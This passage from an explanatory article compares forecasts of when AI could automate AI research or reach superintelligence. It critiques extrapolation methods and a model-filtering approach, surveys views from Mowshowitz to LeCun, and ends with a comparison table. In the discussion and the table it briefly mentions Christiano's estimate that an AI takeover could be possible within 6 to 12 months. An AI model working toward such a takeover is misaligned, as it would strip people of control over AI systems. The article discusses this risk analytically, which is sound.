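| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty |
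| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027, depending on when the speed-up began |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027, if better software alone can drive an explosion |
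| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The straight-line estimate of research taste may give too late a date because it ignores further acceleration from automation. The estimate based on workers' reports ignores this too, but its date could be too early if people exaggerate how much AI helps them. The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual, those methods would all be wrong.

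### What the filtering assumes

The earliest date in the table comes from the filtered model. The group's model simulates many futures, each with different values for uncertain quantities such as the difficulty of automating research. The group kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of those, a SAR arrives by February 2027.

Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 had less than a 4% chance, so filtering his version throws out at least 24 of every 25 simulated futures. Filtering also treats 1.7 as known, although the figure rests on an uncertain measurement and a guess about its causes.

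Suppose, as an invented example, that the true speed-up is 1.7 in 40 of 1,000 simulated futures and about 1.3 in the other 960. Suppose METR's method would give an estimate near 1.7 in 60% of the first group and, by mistake, in 10% of the second. METR would then report about 1.7 in 24 futures where it was true and 96 where it was not. Given only that estimate, the probability that the true speed-up is 1.7 would be 24 of 120, or 20%, but the filter would treat it as certain.

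A result so unlikely under a model is also evidence against the model. Filtering cannot account for this, because it only chooses among futures the model already allows. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusions.

In the median future that the filtering kept, AI matches a median human researcher's research taste by September 2026. That already looks doubtful, because Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is only one kind of research, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better at it, but a system with that much research taste should probably have produced at least one useful design.

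The predicted date moved later when the group kept only futures that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in a typical future that passed the first filter.

The forecast would weaken further if something other than AI caused more of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that extra compute for experiments is a likely cause. METR is confident only in ruling out faster growth in training compute, and 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) notes that the public report omits the specific evidence for this. If AI caused 40% of the acceleration instead of 80%, it would multiply the pace of progress by only 1.25 (2/1.6). That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt expected before the report, and it would remove most of the reason for the new dates.

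### Other forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Some people had predicted 2027 long before METR's report. Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this unlikely. The post credits the company for making a prediction at all, but criticizes it as imprecise and lacking intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

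The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the AI Futures Project's forecast is a little too aggressive. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He warns that small differences in how fast AI accelerates can produce very different dates, so people should also plan for slower progress.

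According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could be possible within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano's dates are for when a disaster could happen, so they are not comparable with a median forecast for a SAR. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

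Patel bases part of his argument on mathematics. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes him on how models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is similar because it contains many fairly easy discoveries that a very persistent and capable system could find. His argument seems most convincing for work such as making code run faster, where a program can measure the result. Many other research questions take months of experiments to answer, and a model cannot shorten those experiments just by being persistent.

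At a conference in October, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner said superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). After Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had already arrived. Musk almost certainly meant something different by the word than the AI Futures Project does, since AI still cannot do most jobs better than the best humans.

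In their September paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others are more cautious and call an intelligence explosion far from certain. Forecasts that average many people's opinions can also be too early. The Metaculus consensus once put human-level AI in 2026, which already looks wrong because the year is almost over and there is no general agreement that such AI exists.

Many of these forecasts could also fail because companies slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. If companies did slow down and no SAR arrived in 2027, nobody would know whether the AI Futures Project had been right about what was technically possible.

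### The case against 2027

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings before writing against the 2027 forecasts on 22 November. He accepts METR's report as evidence about automating AI research, but says it has no bearing on whether a SAR would soon lead to a TED-AI. Mowshowitz expects that step to happen quickly, because a SAR could build better AI. People with later forecasts often reply that even a SAR would still need "last-mile" data from fields outside AI research.

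Tadepalli finds a bottleneck in hard-to-grade tasks plausible but has not studied it enough to take a firm position. His narrower point is sound. METR measured how fast one company's models were improving, mostly on well-specified tasks, so someone who already expected AI to master AI research and then struggle in other fields has little reason to change their mind.

Other critics doubt that AI research is close to automation. In an essay published on 21 November, Ramez Naam extended his comparison of benchmarks and real work to cover Google as well as OpenAI. He says that influential forecasts expect AI to complete tasks in 2027 that would take people years, while both companies' internal data show much shorter horizons and a widening gap. He uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less detail than OpenAI. METR's report covers only Anthropic, so some of the disagreement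 may reflect real differences between companies.

According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further unit of progress requires more research spending. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely but does not rule it out.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models learn from the wrong kind of data. Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* explains his comparison between a model and a four-year-old child. The model's 20 trillion tokens of training text, at three bytes each, come to about 60 terabytes. A child who has been awake for 16,000 hours, receiving two megabytes of visual information a second, has taken in about 115 terabytes without reading anything.

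The comparison exaggerates how much useful information the child receives, because what a person sees changes little from one second to the next. But it does suggest that a shortage of text would not be a shortage of all data. If models could learn efficiently from video and physical experience, they would have a huge new supply. LeCun has started a company, AMI Labs (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), so he has a commercial interest in whether they can.

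He made a related argument on 22 November, in reply to Musk. NDTV quotes him asking how superintelligence could exist without "level-5" self-driving cars, which need no human driver anywhere or in any conditions. He wrote that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while developers have billions of hours of training data. One person replied that the teenager had 17 years of training, and another that self-driving cars already carry passengers. His example is good evidence that AI still needs far more practice than people to learn some skills, but it is weaker evidence against a SAR, because an AI doesn't need to drive to do AI research.

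Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data. He thinks they need to work alongside systems that reason with explicit symbols. The Riemann proof partly supports him, because Lean is a symbolic system and could check every step of Claude's work. The proof also suggests that such combinations can achieve a great deal in fields that have a good checker.

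Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They think organizations will adopt it slowly and that AI will often have to learn through slow, costly experience in the real world. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor, commenting on METR's new time horizons on 20 November, welcomed the more creative tests but thought researchers needed to do much more work to understand what AI can do. The main question, according to the article, is how far progress on tasks that a program can check carries over to work where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

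### The forecasts compared

In this table, "silent" means that the forecast's summary, or the account of it cited above, gives training data no role.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Conditions | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superintelligence | Early 2028 | One possible story, faster than its authors' medians | Synthetic data and paid recordings of human work meet the need |
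| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | None stated | Silent |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | Development as fast as is technically feasible | Silent |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Same | Silent |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | Same | Silent |
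| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Silent |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | Same | Silent |
| Hinton, Bengio and others, September 2026 | Intelligence explosion | No firm date | Far from certain | A possible obstacle |
| Turner, October 2026 | Superintelligence | Possibly October 2027 to April 2028 | None stated | Silent |
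| Christiano, November 2026 | Possible AI takeover | Within 6 to 12 months | Progress continues at its current pace | Silent |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | None stated | Silent |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No deliberate slowdown | Silent |
| Tadepalli, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Unlikely in 2027 | None stated | Data from other fields may limit the step from SAR to TED-AI |
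| LeCun, 2026 | Human-level intelligence | No date | Needs systems that learn from the physical world | Text alone is not enough |

Anyone who extends a trend in AI progress without mentioning data still assumes that developers will keep finding enough useful data to sustain it, as they did in the past. METR saw no sign that a lack of data would stop Anthropic's progress in the following 12 months, which supports that assumption for most of 2027. This supports forecasts of a SAR more than forecasts of TED-AI or superintelligence, because the latter two would also need to master work that AI companies do not do themselves.
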